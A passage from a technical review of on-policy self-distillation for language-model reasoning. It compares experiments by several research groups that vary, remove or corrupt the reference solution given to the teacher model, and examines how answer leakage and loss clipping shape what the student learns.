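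A small example in the paper shows what such scoring can detect. The student had to return all the numbers from 1 to n and wrote `range(1, n + 1)`, which is correct Python. The feedback was "Don't include n." When Qwen3-8B was given that feedback but no corrected program, its predictions differed from the original response mainly at the few tokens that set the end of the range.

The main test used 131 contest questions from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO, averaged over three runs. These gains are not evidence of transfer, because the model apparently trained on the same 131 questions. The researchers withheld half of each question's test cases, which guards against programs written to pass particular tests but not against remembered solutions. The average score on three benchmarks of other skills fell from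 43.5 to 42.4.

Separate experiments on science questions and the use of software tools did keep training and test questions apart. They had no written feedback, so the teacher saw only a successful attempt by the student at the same question. SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67%, with SDPO ahead in seven of ten combinations of model and subject. On chemistry, Olmo-3-7B reached 80.0% with SDPO and 57.5% with GRPO, though GRPO reached 67.7% when the researchers tuned its settings for that model and subject. On biology, both models did worse with SDPO than with GRPO.

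In the programming experiment, Hübotter and colleagues also varied what the teacher saw. Before training, they had the teacher write new programs and checked how often these produced the same output or error as the failed attempt.

| In the teacher's prompt | Student's accuracy after training (%) | Teacher's new program gave the same result as the failed one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 39.9 | 13.7 |
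| A successful program by the student | 42.6 | 12.1 |
| Both | 48.3 | 10.1 |
| Both, and the failed attempt | 44.5 | 30.0 |

Feedback and a correct program each contributed something the other did not. Adding the failed attempt to the prompt made results worse, apparently because it made the teacher more likely to favor the same program. The teacher already processes the attempt when scoring it. A model given a failed attempt in its prompt can imitate it as well as learn from it.

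SDPO depends on how well a model can use the feedback. It clearly beat GRPO on the larger Qwen3 models but did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas in Zhao and colleagues' results the smallest model gained most. The two methods were tested on different tasks and give the teacher different material, so the results may not conflict.

A last experiment trained the model on one hard question at a time, starting without a correct program. On nine questions that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model. The teacher itself solved almost none of these questions after one round of feedback. Its scores could therefore help the student towards a solution that the teacher could not yet produce.

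### Right and wrong attempts together

Two other methods show the teacher the model's correct attempts and use its wrong attempts for contrast. They need reference answers to tell which attempts are correct, but not reference solutions.

In *Semantic Soft Bootstrapping*, Mitra and Ulukus (2025) had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct try each GSM8K problem four times. When the model solved a problem in some attempts but not others, they put a correct attempt and one with the most common wrong answer into the teacher's prompt. They told the teacher to write a detailed new solution that warned of likely errors without mentioning the attempts, and they discarded solutions with a wrong final answer. This left 256 usable examples from 950 problems. They then trained the student, which saw only the problem, to match the teacher's probabilities at each token of the new solution.

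This is self-distillation, but it isn't on-policy, because the student trains on the teacher's text. It is closer to STaR, except that the student learns the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, not only the tokens the teacher wrote.

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 37.6% to 55.4%, compared with 44.8% after GRPO. On AIME 2024, the untrained model solved none of the 30 problems, the GRPO model solved one, and the new model solved four. The training problems were much easier than the test problems, so remembered answers cannot explain the improvement. But the grader accepted only answers in a prescribed box, so better formatting may account for some of the improvement. GRPO was the only comparison. Mitra and Ulukus did not try a teacher that saw only the correct attempt, or no attempts, so the experiment does not show that the contrast with a mistake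 mattered.

*Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Tan and Hong, 2026) keeps training on-policy and adds a second loss to GRPO. From each group of responses, the method, SSOPD, puts the shortest correct one in the teacher's prompt and has the teacher score the opening of the longest wrong one. The short correct response is meant to show an efficient route, and the long wrong one is meant to show where the model persistently makes mistakes. The opening matters most because a better choice there could avoid the long series of wrong steps that follows.

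The weight of the added loss depends on the share p of correct responses in the group:

weight = 0.5 × 4p(1 − p)

The weight is 0.5 when half of the responses are correct, about 0.22 when one in eight is, and zero when all or none are. SSOPD therefore cannot help with problems that the model never solves, where a reference solution would seem most valuable.

| Average accuracy on the three competition sets (%) | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
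|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| SSOPD | 38.3 | 63.0 | 65.6 |
| OPSD with reference solutions | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |

Tan and Hong conclude that a strong enough model can use its own successes in place of outside solutions, but that smaller models still need those solutions. That may be right, but the comparison is weak. The GRPO and OPSD figures exactly match the best-checkpoint figures in Zhao and colleagues' paper, so they probably come from those runs. SSOPD leads GRPO by well under one point on the two smaller models. Tan and Hong varied the weight of the added loss on only one set, and two of the three alternative weights gave no advantage over GRPO there. They did not test other ways of pairing responses, such as a random correct one with a random wrong one.

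Some newer methods put an explicit diagnosis in the teacher's prompt. In *Learning from Evolving Errors* (2026), a separate generator quotes the first faulty step of a failed attempt and writes advice on repairing it. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which a critic copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. Training against a teacher that had read this corrected attempt gave accuracy 5.3 points higher than training against one that had read the reference solution. The first teacher's probabilities differed from the student's mainly at the mistakes, while the second's also differed at steps the student had got right.

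### What the solution contributed

All these methods improve on the model they start from, and most of the gains in mathematics are on new problems. But the teacher in Zhao and colleagues' main experiments had another advantage besides seeing the solution, so the student's gains there may not come from what the teacher learned by reading it.

Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they work like reasoning models. The student wrote its training responses with this mode off, while the teacher scored them with it on, and the tests also had it on. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the teacher and student had the same prompt, mode and model, they would agree perfectly at the start and the loss would be zero. With the same mode and model, any initial difference would come from the solution. Because the modes don't match, the teacher and student differ even without a solution, and part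 of the gain may come from learning to reason more like the model in thinking mode.

A solution in the prompt can also affect the teacher in ways unrelated to the problem. Ichihara and colleagues note that it may change the teacher's notation, style and when it stops, as any well-written mathematics might. Robert and Qader also warn about Qwen models, the only ones Zhao and colleagues tested. Earlier studies found that even random training signals could raise these models' scores, but not those of Llama or OLMo models.

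The comparisons with GRPO and fine-tuning don't isolate the effect of access to a solution, because those methods differ from OPSD in many other ways. A direct test would repeat the same training without the solution in the teacher's prompt (a reference-free control), or with the solution to a different problem. Zhao and colleagues reported neither test, but later studies have tried both.

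## Experiments that remove, swap or corrupt the reference

Several groups ran such experiments in the second half of 2026, changing only the extra text in the teacher's prompt. They removed the solution, kept only its final answer, replaced it with the solution to another problem, or added mistakes to it. If the student still improves as much, the original gain probably did not depend on the part that changed.

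### Training without the solution

AMPLE-MATH, a collection by Zhang and colleagues, contains 5,319 math problems, each with six versions of the reference. The shortest version is just the correct answer, and the other five all end in that answer. The gist adds the central method, and the key points list the main steps. The other three are a polished solution, a narrative summary, and the full trace, which is the long exploratory reasoning that originally led to the answer. For the problem 6 × (5 − 2) + 4, the gist is one sentence about the order of operations. The full trace begins "Okay, let's see" and later includes a second check that the answer is 22.

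The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps with each version and with a reference-free control. In another control, they gave the teacher the answer to a different problem and presented it as the right one. They turned thinking mode off for the student's training responses and on for the teacher and the tests, as Zhao and colleagues did. Before training, the model scored 80.2% on 384 problems held back for testing and 36.8% on 90 competition problems.

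| Extra text in the teacher's prompt | Average length (tokens) | Gain on held-back problems, step 100 (points) | Gain on competition problems, step 50 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.80 | 4.07 |
| Answer to another problem | 13 | 1.67 | 4.14 |
| Correct answer | 13 | 2.41 | 3.73 |
| Gist | 76 | 2.15 | 4.35 |
| Key points | 284 | 2.80 | 3.61 |
| Polished solution | 526 | 3.10 | 4.91 |
| Summary | 841 | 2.54 | 3.61 |
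| Full trace | 4,916 | 2.38 | 2.29 |

Most of the improvement occurred without any reference, and a wrong reference answer did no harm. Longer references did not help more. On the competition problems, no version reliably beat the control, and the full trace did somewhat worse.

Of the six versions, the polished solution has the strongest evidence of a contribution of its own. Over three training runs, it beat the control by 1.30 points on the held-back problems (95% interval 0.20 to 2.41), or about 20 of 1,536 responses. But comparing six versions makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. In the test that covered all six, the polished solution's p-value was 0.024 by itself and 0.15 after correction for the number of comparisons.

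The gains in Zhang and colleagues' experiment fit the explanation that the student learns from the teacher's thinking mode. They were largest on 128 problems that the untrained model had failed on all four tries with thinking off but solved 62% of the time with thinking on. The two modes use the same parameters, so training one can change the other. In a separate run on Zhao and colleagues' original data, nearly all the gain came from 49 competition problems that the untrained model already solved on some of its twelve tries. Average accuracy rose by 5.6 points there while pass@12 fell by 7.8 points, which is the pattern of sharpening.

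SmolLM3-3B, a model from a different family, gives a less tidy picture. These are the changes from its untrained accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Extra text in the teacher's prompt | Thinking on, step 50 | Thinking on, step 100 | Thinking off, step 50 | Thinking off, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.59 | −5.25 | +13.24 | −10.39 |
| Correct answer | +0.87 | −5.03 | +11.91 | −10.09 |
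| Full trace | +2.58 | −2.19 | +2.60 | +2.76 |

With thinking on, using the full trace gave a score 2.0 points higher than using no reference at step 50. By step 100, all three students had fallen below their starting point, and the trace had only made the drop smaller. With thinking off, the control scored more than ten points higher than the trace at step 50 but 13 points lower at step 100.

Judging by the length of their responses, the students trained without a reference seem to have learned to reason at length in a mode meant for short answers, which helped them at first but later became excessive. With thinking off, the untrained model wrote 833 tokens on average. At step 50, the students wrote 5,760 tokens after training without a reference and 1,809 after training with the full trace. By step 100, 43% of responses from the students trained without a reference hit the length limit.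 Training with the trace apparently limited this growth, which may account for some of the trace's advantage.

### When the student also thinks at length

Zhang and colleagues also removed the mismatch between teacher and student by letting the student write its training responses with thinking on. The table shows accuracy at step 50, with thinking on in every test.

| Model and reference | Before training | Student trained with thinking off | Student trained with thinking on |
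|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, correct answer | 80.2% | 83.6% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, polished solution | 80.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, full trace | 80.2% | 82.4% | 75.1% |
| SmolLM3-3B, full trace | 82.2% | 84.8% | 78.0% |

The change turned every gain into a loss. Ichihara and colleagues made the same change when training Qwen3-1.7B and also lost the benefit. The usual training had added 5.6 points on AIME 2024, but with this change the model scored 49.2%, slightly below its 49.9% before training.

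The references may not have caused the damage, because the student's mode, the length of its responses and the share of each response that the teacher scored all changed together. Thinking responses could run to more than 20,000 tokens, but the loss still covered only the first 1,024. Zhang and colleagues tried scoring the first 4,096 tokens instead, or four short stretches spread over the whole response. Both seemed to gain about four points, but mainly because the researchers had picked earlier checkpoints for them. After the same number of training steps, neither was reliably better.

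Another possible explanation is that a teacher with the solution in its prompt gives low probability to expressions of doubt, so training teaches the student to stop checking its work. Zhang and colleagues tested this on words such as "wait", "but", "check" and "mistake". The teacher gave these words lower probabilities than the student did with every version of the reference, but this was also true for short responses, where training had helped. In four further runs on short responses, the researchers dropped the loss at correction words or cut it to a tenth. Accuracy was 0.65 to 0.78 points lower than in the matching runs, well within the noise, and the students used the words about as often as before. These results make the explanation less convincing but do not rule it out for long responses. The runs also only removed or reduced the penalty on correction words, which is different from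 rewarding them.

In a third measurement, Zhang and colleagues compared how much the teacher's probabilities differed from the student's on correct and incorrect responses to the same problem. With the full trace in its prompt, the teacher favoured correct responses more when they were short and incorrect ones more when they were long. This effect was weaker in the first 1,024 tokens, which are the ones the student trained on, so the teacher's preference for wrong reasoning explains the losses less well than it first seemed to.

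### Solutions to other problems

Ichihara and colleagues kept a worked solution in the teacher's prompt but took it from a different problem. They told the teacher in the prompt that the example was neither a solution nor a hint for the current problem. They tested three models on the same competition sets as Zhao and colleagues. For the smallest model, the teacher had thinking on and the student had it off, as before. For the two larger models, thinking was off for both teacher and student, and also during testing. The table gives average accuracy over the three sets.

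| Extra text in the teacher's prompt | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.9% | 18.7% | 20.4% |
| None | 41.0% | 0.8% | not tested |
| Correct answer | 39.4% | 15.3% | not tested |
| Solution to the same problem | 40.5% | 23.1% | 31.1% |
| Solution to another problem | 41.2% | 26.1% | 41.4% |

Giving the teacher another problem's solution worked best in eight of the nine combinations of model and test set, and was 0.07 points behind in the ninth. For the smallest model, the problem's own solution did no better than an empty prompt. The models also succeeded on the same problems whichever solution the teacher had. On 22 problems that the untrained Qwen3-1.7B never solved in 48 tries, OPSD, the version with other problems' solutions and the control with no reference each produced three correct responses out of 1,056.

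The results for Qwen3-4B look different because its teacher had no advantage from thinking mode. When the reference contained only the answer, the model performed worse after training than before. Only complete worked solutions helped, even if they were for a different problem.

The 0.8% in that column is strange. Teacher and student were the same at the start, so training should have changed almost nothing, but it destroyed the model. The cap on each token's contribution to the loss may be responsible. Ichihara and colleagues used 0.05 for the smallest model, but one millionth for Qwen3-4B and one ten-millionth for Qwen3-8B. A contribution above the cap no longer affects the update. In the earlier example, where the teacher gives 16 the higher probability and the student gives it to 12, the contribution of 16 exceeds the cap and drops out. The loss then falls if the student makes 12 even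 more likely, which moves it further from the teacher. A cap of 0.05 has this effect only where teacher and student differ a good deal, but a cap of one millionth has it almost everywhere. Tiny random differences could then grow until the model no longer worked.

Ichihara and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the runs on the larger models are weak evidence of what students learn by imitating a teacher. The failure of the bare answer would also be weaker evidence than it seems, because adding the answer raised accuracy from 0.8% to 15.3%.

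They also checked the effect of blank padding that their program had inserted between the prompt and the response, which shifted the response's position in both models' input. When they moved the padding to the front, the gap widened: Qwen3-4B averaged 20.0% with the problem's own solution and 30.8% with another problem's.

The larger models also had room for easy gains with thinking off. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 21.1% on AIME 2025 with thinking off and 67.4% with it on. After training, it scored only about 64% with thinking on, whichever solution the teacher had read. The gains with thinking off may therefore come largely from the model learning to do in that mode what it could already do with thinking on.

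Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, obtained a similar ranking with Qwen3-8B. They trained it for 300 steps on a different collection of problems and tested it with thinking off on four sets, where it averaged 35.6% before training. With thinking off for the teacher too, the average rose to 59.5% when the teacher was given the correct solution and to 67.6% when it was given a solution to another problem. With a thinking teacher, the model reached 59.4% with the solution and 60.3% without it. Training on science questions instead, with correct references and thinking off for the teacher, raised the average on another group of tests only from 52.8% to 53.3%. Their runs with thinking off for both models used an equally small cap, so the same doubt applies to them.

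They also tried to trace what the student had picked up. Let S be the student's probabilities for the next token, T the teacher's with the solution in its prompt, and N the teacher's without it. Then

log T − log S = (log T − log N) + (log N − log S)

The first bracket is what the solution adds to the teacher's scores, and the second is what the teacher would have contributed without it. During training, the student's probabilities shifted more towards the untrained model's behaviour in thinking mode than in the direction of the first bracket. But when Shrestha and Tessier repeated the comparison with a different problem in the teacher's prompt, much of the agreement with both directions remained. Most of what they measured was therefore a general change in the student's behaviour that had little to do with any particular problem.

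In AMPLE-MATH, Zhang and colleagues replaced the polished solution with one of similar length from another problem, which lowered accuracy by 1.95 points. The same swap with the key points lowered it by 2.15 points. The students trained with swapped references ended 1.63 and 0.65 points above the untrained model, about the same as the control without a reference or slightly worse.

The wording of the prompts may explain the conflict. Ichihara and colleagues told the teacher that the example belonged to a different problem, so it could still show what good work looks like. Zhang and colleagues presented the text as a reference and told the teacher to use it, which would make an unrelated solution misleading. Chance may also contribute, because each swap was run only once. Four runs with the full trace that differed only in their random seed gained between 1.24 and 3.06 points, a spread almost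 as large as the loss from swapping. Ichihara and colleagues also trained only once per condition, so their repeated tests measure how much a trained model's answers vary but not how much results vary between training runs.

### Faulty, trivial and physics examples

Ichihara and colleagues next tested what another problem's solution has to contain to work as a reference. They used a single example for every training problem. In the example, the task is to find the smallest possible a + b + c when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and a/77 + b/91 + c/143 = 1. The correct solution shows that b + 3c has to be a multiple of 13, takes the smallest one, 13, and arrives at 79. The corrupted version uses the same argument, except for the unjustified claim that b + 3c must be at least 26, and arrives at 81. These are the averages for Qwen3-4B, with thinking off throughout.

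| Example in the teacher's prompt | Length of solution (tokens) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 18.7% |
| A different mathematical example each time | varies | 26.1% |
| One correct solution | 204 | 28.5% |
| The same solution with the error | 204 | 29.6% |
| The same solution written out at length | 742 | 26.0% |
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 18 | 4.3% |
| Physics problems with solutions | varies | 15.9% |

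A single example worked at least as well as changing examples, and an error in it did no harm. Each condition was run only once, so the faulty solution's one-point lead over the correct one is not meaningful. The example's field of mathematics did not seem to matter either. In a separate test on algebra problems, geometry examples did slightly better than algebra examples, but only because of one problem about a circle and a parabola.

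The trivial sum and the physics examples show that not every text works. The student trained with 1 + 1 wrote about 19,000 tokens per response, three times as many as the others. After training with physics examples, only about half of the responses contained a valid answer. Of those that did, 32% were correct, compared with 28% after training with the changing mathematical examples. Responses that reach an answer are probably more often on easy problems, so this doesn't show that physics helped. It suggests that the physics examples mainly damaged how the model finishes a response and may have done little harm to its reasoning. Ichihara and colleagues point out that the physics solutions also differed from the mathematical ones in source, notation and prompt wording.

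### Wrong solutions by a stronger model

In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference solutions with incorrect solutions to the same problems. A larger expert model tried each training problem three times. The researchers kept the problems it had solved at least once and failed at least once, so that correct and incorrect traces covered the same problems. They gave the teacher either correct or incorrect traces, and for comparison they also fine-tuned students directly on the same traces. The students were Qwen3-4B, which worked on text, and Qwen3-VL-4B, which also reads images and solved problems with diagrams.

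| Training | Text problems (points) | Problems with images (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OPSD, correct expert traces | +1.95 | +3.69 |
| OPSD, incorrect expert traces | +1.95 | +2.98 |
| OPSD, the student's own correct traces | +0.83 | +1.02 |
| Fine-tuning, correct expert traces | −5.65 | +2.06 |
| Fine-tuning, incorrect expert traces | +0.56 | +0.93 |

Whether the expert's answer was right made little difference to the OPSD students. Who wrote the trace mattered more, since the student's own correct traces helped less than the expert's wrong ones.

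Radevski and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning needs correct traces, while OPSD does not. This holds for problems with images, but on text problems, fine-tuning on correct traces did far worse than fine-tuning on incorrect ones. They attribute this to some factor other than correctness. Fine-tuning on reference solutions also lowered accuracy in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

To locate the gains, the researchers sorted the test problems with images by whether the expert and the untrained student had solved them. OPSD made no difference on problems both had solved. On the 3,044 problems only the expert had solved, it raised accuracy from 26.6% by 11.8 points with correct traces and 11.1 with incorrect ones, while fine-tuning raised it by 5.3 and 2.1 points. The student may have acquired some of the expert's ability, but these problems are also easier than those neither had solved, so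 any improvement would tend to show up there first. Even on the problems neither had solved, OPSD raised accuracy by about five points.

The two kinds of trace worked equally well because they changed the teacher's probabilities in nearly the same way. At each token, training pushes the student in the direction given by the difference between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. Radevski and colleagues compared the directions produced by different texts in the teacher's prompt, using 500 training problems. A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The table compares each text with a correct trace. The strength of the push is the average divergence per token, which for the correct trace was 0.19 on text and 0.15 on images.

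| Text in the teacher's prompt | Strength, text | Cosine, text | Strength, images | Cosine, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second correct trace | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| An incorrect trace | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| The correct trace with a wrong final answer | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| A correct trace for another problem | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.34 |

An incorrect trace agreed with a correct one almost as well as a second correct trace did. The differences were concentrated near the end of the response, where the student states its answer, but those tokens made up only 0.7% of the text responses and 2.3% of those about images. Moreover, 69% of the responses reached the 1,024-token limit before stating an answer. A wrong answer in the teacher's prompt can do little damage if the student never reaches an answer, which may also be why another problem's answer was harmless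 in AMPLE-MATH.

The errors were probably mild, too, because the expert could solve all of these problems at least some of the time. On the party problem, a near miss might set up 0.75 × 16 correctly and then calculate 11. Such a trace still favours 16 over 12 at the point where GPT-3.5 went wrong. A trace that subtracted the absent guests twice would favour 12 and reinforce the student's mistake. Radevski and colleagues did not train on problems that the expert always failed, where such errors should be more common. Their result shows that a teacher can help without the right answer, but it may still need a sensible method.

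### How much of a solution to show

Other studies use a correct solution to the right problem but vary how much of that solution the teacher is given. In AMPLE-MATH, the amount made little difference to Qwen3-1.7B. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the full solution with three short hints that were not supposed to reveal the answer. One named a strategy, another described the problem without relying on any method, and the third gave only the problem's category. For Christina's party, the category might be "arithmetic word problem about rates". The figures are averages over the three competition sets, with the best checkpoint chosen separately for each set, which inflates the scores in every row except the first.

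| Teacher's hint | Average length (tokens) | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 657 | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Strategy | 39 | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Description | 25 | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 18 | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Answer only | not reported | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

For the two larger models, every shorter text worked at least as well as the full solution. Tian and colleagues repeated the training three times each with the solution, the description and the category. Averaged over all checkpoints, Qwen3-4B scored about one point higher with the description or category than with the solution, and Qwen3-8B about half a point higher. Both models scored higher with these hints in every run. The smallest model did slightly better with the full solution, but the difference was smaller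 than the variation between runs.

Tian and colleagues suggest that a full solution ties the teacher to one derivation, while a hint lets it judge whatever route the student has taken. But a category of 18 tokens gives the teacher almost no information it could not infer from the problem. The teacher had thinking on and the student had it off, so most of the gain in every row may come from that difference. The study did not train a student without any hint, which would have settled whether it does.

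Saadi and Wang (2026), in *One Teacher, Many Views*, provide better evidence that a full solution influences the teacher in unwanted ways. They gave the teacher two different correct solutions to the same problem and had it score the same response with each. At some positions, the teacher's most likely next tokens were almost entirely different between the two solutions. This is compatible with the high agreement that Radevski and colleagues measured between correct traces, because they averaged over whole responses, which can hide sharp disagreements at a few tokens.

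As a remedy, Saadi and Wang hide a random 30 or 40% of the solution's tokens, repeat this four times with different gaps, and average the teacher's four sets of probabilities. Predictions that depend on one particular phrase then lose weight, while those that most of the solution supports remain. On the three competition sets, the averaged teacher beat the ordinary one by a small margin for all four models: 0.5 points for Qwen3-14B, 1.3 for Qwen3-8B, 1.2 for Qwen3-4B and 1.1 for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. With one masked copy instead of four, the DeepSeek model gained only 0.2 points, so most of its gain came from averaging.

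### Results that still favour the solution

The experiment with images is the strongest evidence that students can learn something from the content of a solution. Qwen3-VL-4B has no thinking mode to imitate, so the trace was the only initial difference between teacher and student. Radevski and colleagues also did not use the tight cap that makes the results for text models hard to interpret. The student gained about three points even from incorrect traces, and a trace for another problem produced only about a quarter of the push, in a rather different direction. But the researchers measured that push only before training, and did not test how much a student would gain from training on other problems' traces.

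In SmolLM3-3B, the full trace raised accuracy with thinking on by 2.41 to 2.93 points at step 50, depending on the run. Without a reference, the gain was 0.20 to 1.11 points. The advantage is small and disappears when the model answers with thinking off, but it is unlikely to be due to the random seed, since the worst run with the trace beat the best run without it.

For Qwen3-1.7B, the polished solution helped most on problems that the untrained model had always failed with thinking off, where the gain was 7.0 points, compared with 4.0 without a reference. A worked solution should be most useful on such problems, but this is one of several comparisons that Zhang and colleagues made after splitting the test set into three groups. The two swaps in AMPLE-MATH are consistent with this result, since unrelated solutions of the same length did worse than the real ones.

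The benefit did not depend on the final answer in any of these cases. Where the solution helped at all, the useful part seems to have been its approach to the problem, which a nearly correct or incomplete solution can also provide.

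## Measurements of how the answer leaks into the training signal

A solution in the teacher's prompt changes its probabilities even where the student gains nothing from the content, so several groups have examined which words the teacher then favours. Suppose the student has just finished a step. It can write "so", which draws a conclusion, or "wait", which reopens the step. The student gives "so" a probability of 0.85 and "wait" 0.15, while a copy that has read the solution gives them 0.88 and 0.12 (the numbers are invented). The teacher's signal for a token is

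log p(token | problem, solution, prefix) − log p(token | problem, prefix)

where the prefix is the part of the response the student has already written. With natural logarithms, the signal is +0.03 for "so" and −0.22 for "wait". Training towards the teacher therefore makes the student less likely to reopen the step, whether or not the step was right.

### The words a teacher rewards

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, point out that this difference is the pointwise mutual information between the next token and the reference solution. Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two things occur together than they would if they were unrelated. By Bayes' rule, a token scores well if it makes that particular solution more probable, and the scores over a whole response add up to how much the response does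 so. (This assumes that the model's probabilities are consistent with one another, which may not be true of a language model.) A correct response that takes a different route can therefore score badly.

They calculated the signal on responses by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to AIME 2025 problems. It was strongly positive for words such as "Given", "Assign" and "holds", and strongly negative for "Wait", "Maybe", "Alternatively" and "Let", though "Let" hardly expresses doubt as the other three do. A few tokens scored below −20, meaning the teacher gave them a probability about 500 million times lower than the student did. The evidence is one annotated response and a plot of many tokens, without an average for each word.

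*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison, in which two teachers scored the same response and only one had information about the answer. In a response that ended in a wrong answer, the informed teacher gave the two words of "But wait" scores of −1.96 and −4.97. It also penalised "but" (−12.70) and "Maybe" (−1.64) in a response that ended correctly. After training, "wait" appeared 2.54 times per 1,000 tokens instead of 3.85.

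*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) reports that models trained with OPSD began to cite a "reference solution" that was not in their prompt. They did this increasingly often over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. This does not show that one trend caused the other.

### Doubt and accuracy

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured what a model writes when it can see a solution. They gave a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 100 problems that it usually failed, and counted how often it used ten words that express doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check". The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

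| Extra text in the prompt | Accuracy | Length (tokens) | Words of doubt | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its exploratory reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution, including the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Most of the fall from 182.5 to 8.8 comes from the shorter responses, but the rate also dropped by two thirds. A short solution had little effect on either length or doubt. Many OPSD experiments also use short solutions, so the figures for the full solution probably exaggerate the effect in those experiments.

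The researchers then fine-tuned the model on either 800 correct responses written with the full solution in view or 800 correct responses written without it. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 20.2% with the first set and to 51.0% with the second. On MATH500, it fell from 92.2% to 65.5% with the first set and to 90.9% with the second. Correct answers were evidently not enough to make the responses good training material. However, the responses written with the solution in view were also about one-sixth as long, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of losing doubt from the effect of losing reasoning in general.

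*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, reports a similar experiment on five models, each fine-tuned on 800 of its own traces without expressions of doubt. All five then did worse on AIME 2024. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, so the problem is not limited to the smallest models.

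Kim and colleagues found that on-policy training with SDPO, using a teacher given the full solution, cut the 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. Removing the exploratory reasoning from the teacher's solution made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it. Letting the teacher slowly follow the student made performance worse, apparently because a more confident student made the teacher even more confident.

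These losses seem to contradict the gains that Hübotter and colleagues reported for SDPO in chemistry and programming, where responses also became shorter. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the problems were. The chemistry questions came in six main types, and the programming experiment tested the model on its training questions, whereas their own mathematical training set had 14,000 distinct problems. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 128 problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. But the smallest training sets hurt scores on AIME 2024 and MATH500 the most, so expressing doubt may help mainly on unfamiliar problems.

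To test whether losing these words could itself cause harm, they penalised the ten words during GRPO, even in correct responses. The model wrote less and became less accurate, though the decline was smaller than under SDPO. This shows that suppressing doubt can lower accuracy, but not that it explains most of SDPO's losses, since the penalty also applied to useful checks that had led to correct answers.

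Two results fit the leakage account less well. In AMPLE-MATH, removing the loss at correction words did not help. In *Purified OPSD* (Shen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), the number of correction words across the test responses fell from about 73,000 to 40,000 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 71,000 to 115,000 for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Nearly all of that increase was the word "wait", and the DeepSeek model's accuracy also declined. The leakage account predicts less hesitation, so it cannot by itself explain why hesitation increased while accuracy fell. The extra words may be repetition rather than real checking.

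### Moving towards the teacher or away from it

If a teacher given the solution discourages useful reasoning, moving the student away from that teacher might help. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* on three Qwen3 models, with thinking mode off for both teacher and student during training and every test.

Training first used plain KL divergence, without a cap on any token's contribution. For Qwen3-1.7B, the student's divergence from the teacher fell from about 0.064 to 0.045, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 also fell, from 14.8% to about 9.4%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 16 tries fell from 43.3% to 30.0%, and its average response length fell from 3,900 to 2,500 tokens.

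With the cap, or clipping threshold, set to 10⁻⁷, accuracy rose instead, from 26.3% to 49.6% for Qwen3-8B, whose responses more than doubled in length. Yet the student's divergence from the teacher increased throughout training, even though the loss was meant to reduce it.

The paper proves why this can happen. Once clipped tokens drop out, the update is exactly the same as training towards a different target, in which the clipped tokens' share of the teacher's probability is handed out again in proportion to the student's own probabilities:

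target(v) = q(v) × [v is not clipped] + Q × p(v)

Here *p* is the student's probability, *q* is the teacher's, the bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and *Q* is the total probability that the teacher gives to clipped tokens. In the example at the start, "so" contributes 0.88 × ln(0.88 / 0.85) = 0.031 to the divergence, and "wait" contributes −0.027.

| Clipping threshold | Clipped token | Target for "so" | Target for "wait" |
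|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 10⁻⁷ | "so" | 0.88 × 0.85 = 0.748 | 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.15 = 0.252 |

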